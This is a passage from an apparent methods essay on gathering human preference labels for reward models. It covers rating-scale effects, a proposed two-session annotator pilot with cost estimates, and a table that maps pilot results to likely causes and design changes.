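The reply is harder to apply to changes in the question itself. In the delivery game, everyone had learned the same points, so the researchers knew which values they were trying to preserve. There is no such record of what an annotator values when she compares two apologies to a landlord. If she forms her preference while answering, she may have no earlier preference to preserve.

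Designers can also misjudge how a question will affect people's answers. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where a path ended up, including the effects of luck. Instead, the only clear shift in answers was towards regret, which concerns the quality of the decisions.

A team can partly test for this by collecting two-option choices on the same pairs before and after training, with an untrained group for comparison. Teaching annotators what the grades mean should change how often they choose "much better" but should rarely change which answer they prefer. If trained annotators switch answers more often than untrained ones, the training has changed their judgements as well as how they use the form. That may be fine if the developer wants annotators to apply a company standard,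 but it is a problem if the labels are supposed to represent users.

### A pilot

A small pilot could show which annotator model is closest to the truth for a particular team and task. Suppose 40 annotators judge the same 60 pairs in two sessions, two weeks apart. In the second session:

- 20 pairs return unchanged on a five-grade form.
- 20 return on that form with the answers in the opposite order.
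- 20 return on a different form, with half the annotators going from three grades to five and the other half from five to three.

A separate group of 100 people makes two-option choices on the last 20 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 for a share of 0.6. Most of those pairs should have a modest majority, because the models' predictions differ most there. A few of the other 40 pairs should include an answer that the team has deliberately made worse, to catch careless responses. All 60 pairs can serve as shared calibration items because every annotator sees them.

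This design needs 6,800 comparisons. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, text participants averaged 79 seconds per comparison, including two slider ratings. At that speed, the pilot would take about 150 hours and cost about $1,800 at the study's rate of $12 an hour, before recruitment fees. The team should recruit a few extra people, since about one in ten text participants failed the study's attention check.

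The pilot can also replace the assumed 30% with a measured time for each form. Participants in that study got faster during the session while their ratings stayed stable, so whichever form came later would look quicker. Having half the annotators start with one form and half with the other balances out this effect.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People repeat their own choices but disagree with each other | Stable differences in taste | Sample more people and keep minority labels |
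| People contradict themselves even when one answer is damaged | Careless ticks | Shorten sessions and monitor attention before adding grades |
| People contradict themselves only on undamaged pairs | Weak or missing preferences | Allow ties and "can't tell", and spend more on new pairs |
| Self-agreement falls when the order changes | A habit of favouring one position | Randomise and record the order, and include it in the model |
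| Three-grade labels average closer to 0.5 than five-grade labels | Closest-grade rule with a small wobble | Use five grades or a two-option form |
| Both graded forms match the two-option share | Labels are roughly unbiased | Use soft labels and keep the tie |
| The graded forms match each other but not the share | Reports of strength, or estimates that lean towards 0.5 | Train on direction for the share, or on strength if that is the goal |
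| People choose the same answers but different grades | Personal cut-points | Give new annotators the shared pairs and fit their cut-points |

Several of these results could occur together. Careless ticks, for example, lower self-agreement on every pair and pull all the averages towards 0.5, so the team should estimate the lapse rate from the damaged pairs before interpreting the rest. If both graded forms average 0.5 on pairs with a modest majority, the closest-grade rule without a wobble is a likely explanation, and a form without a tie is worth trying.

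The pilot is too small to train a reward model, so it can narrow the choice of form but can't measure the effect on accuracy. To measure that, the team would train one model on each remaining form, spending the same amount on labels for each. If three-grade labels take 30% longer, a budget that buys 10,000 of them would buy 13,000 two-option ticks. The team should then test both models on two-option choices made by people who labelled none of the training data, so that neither model scores higher for having learned its own annotators' habits.
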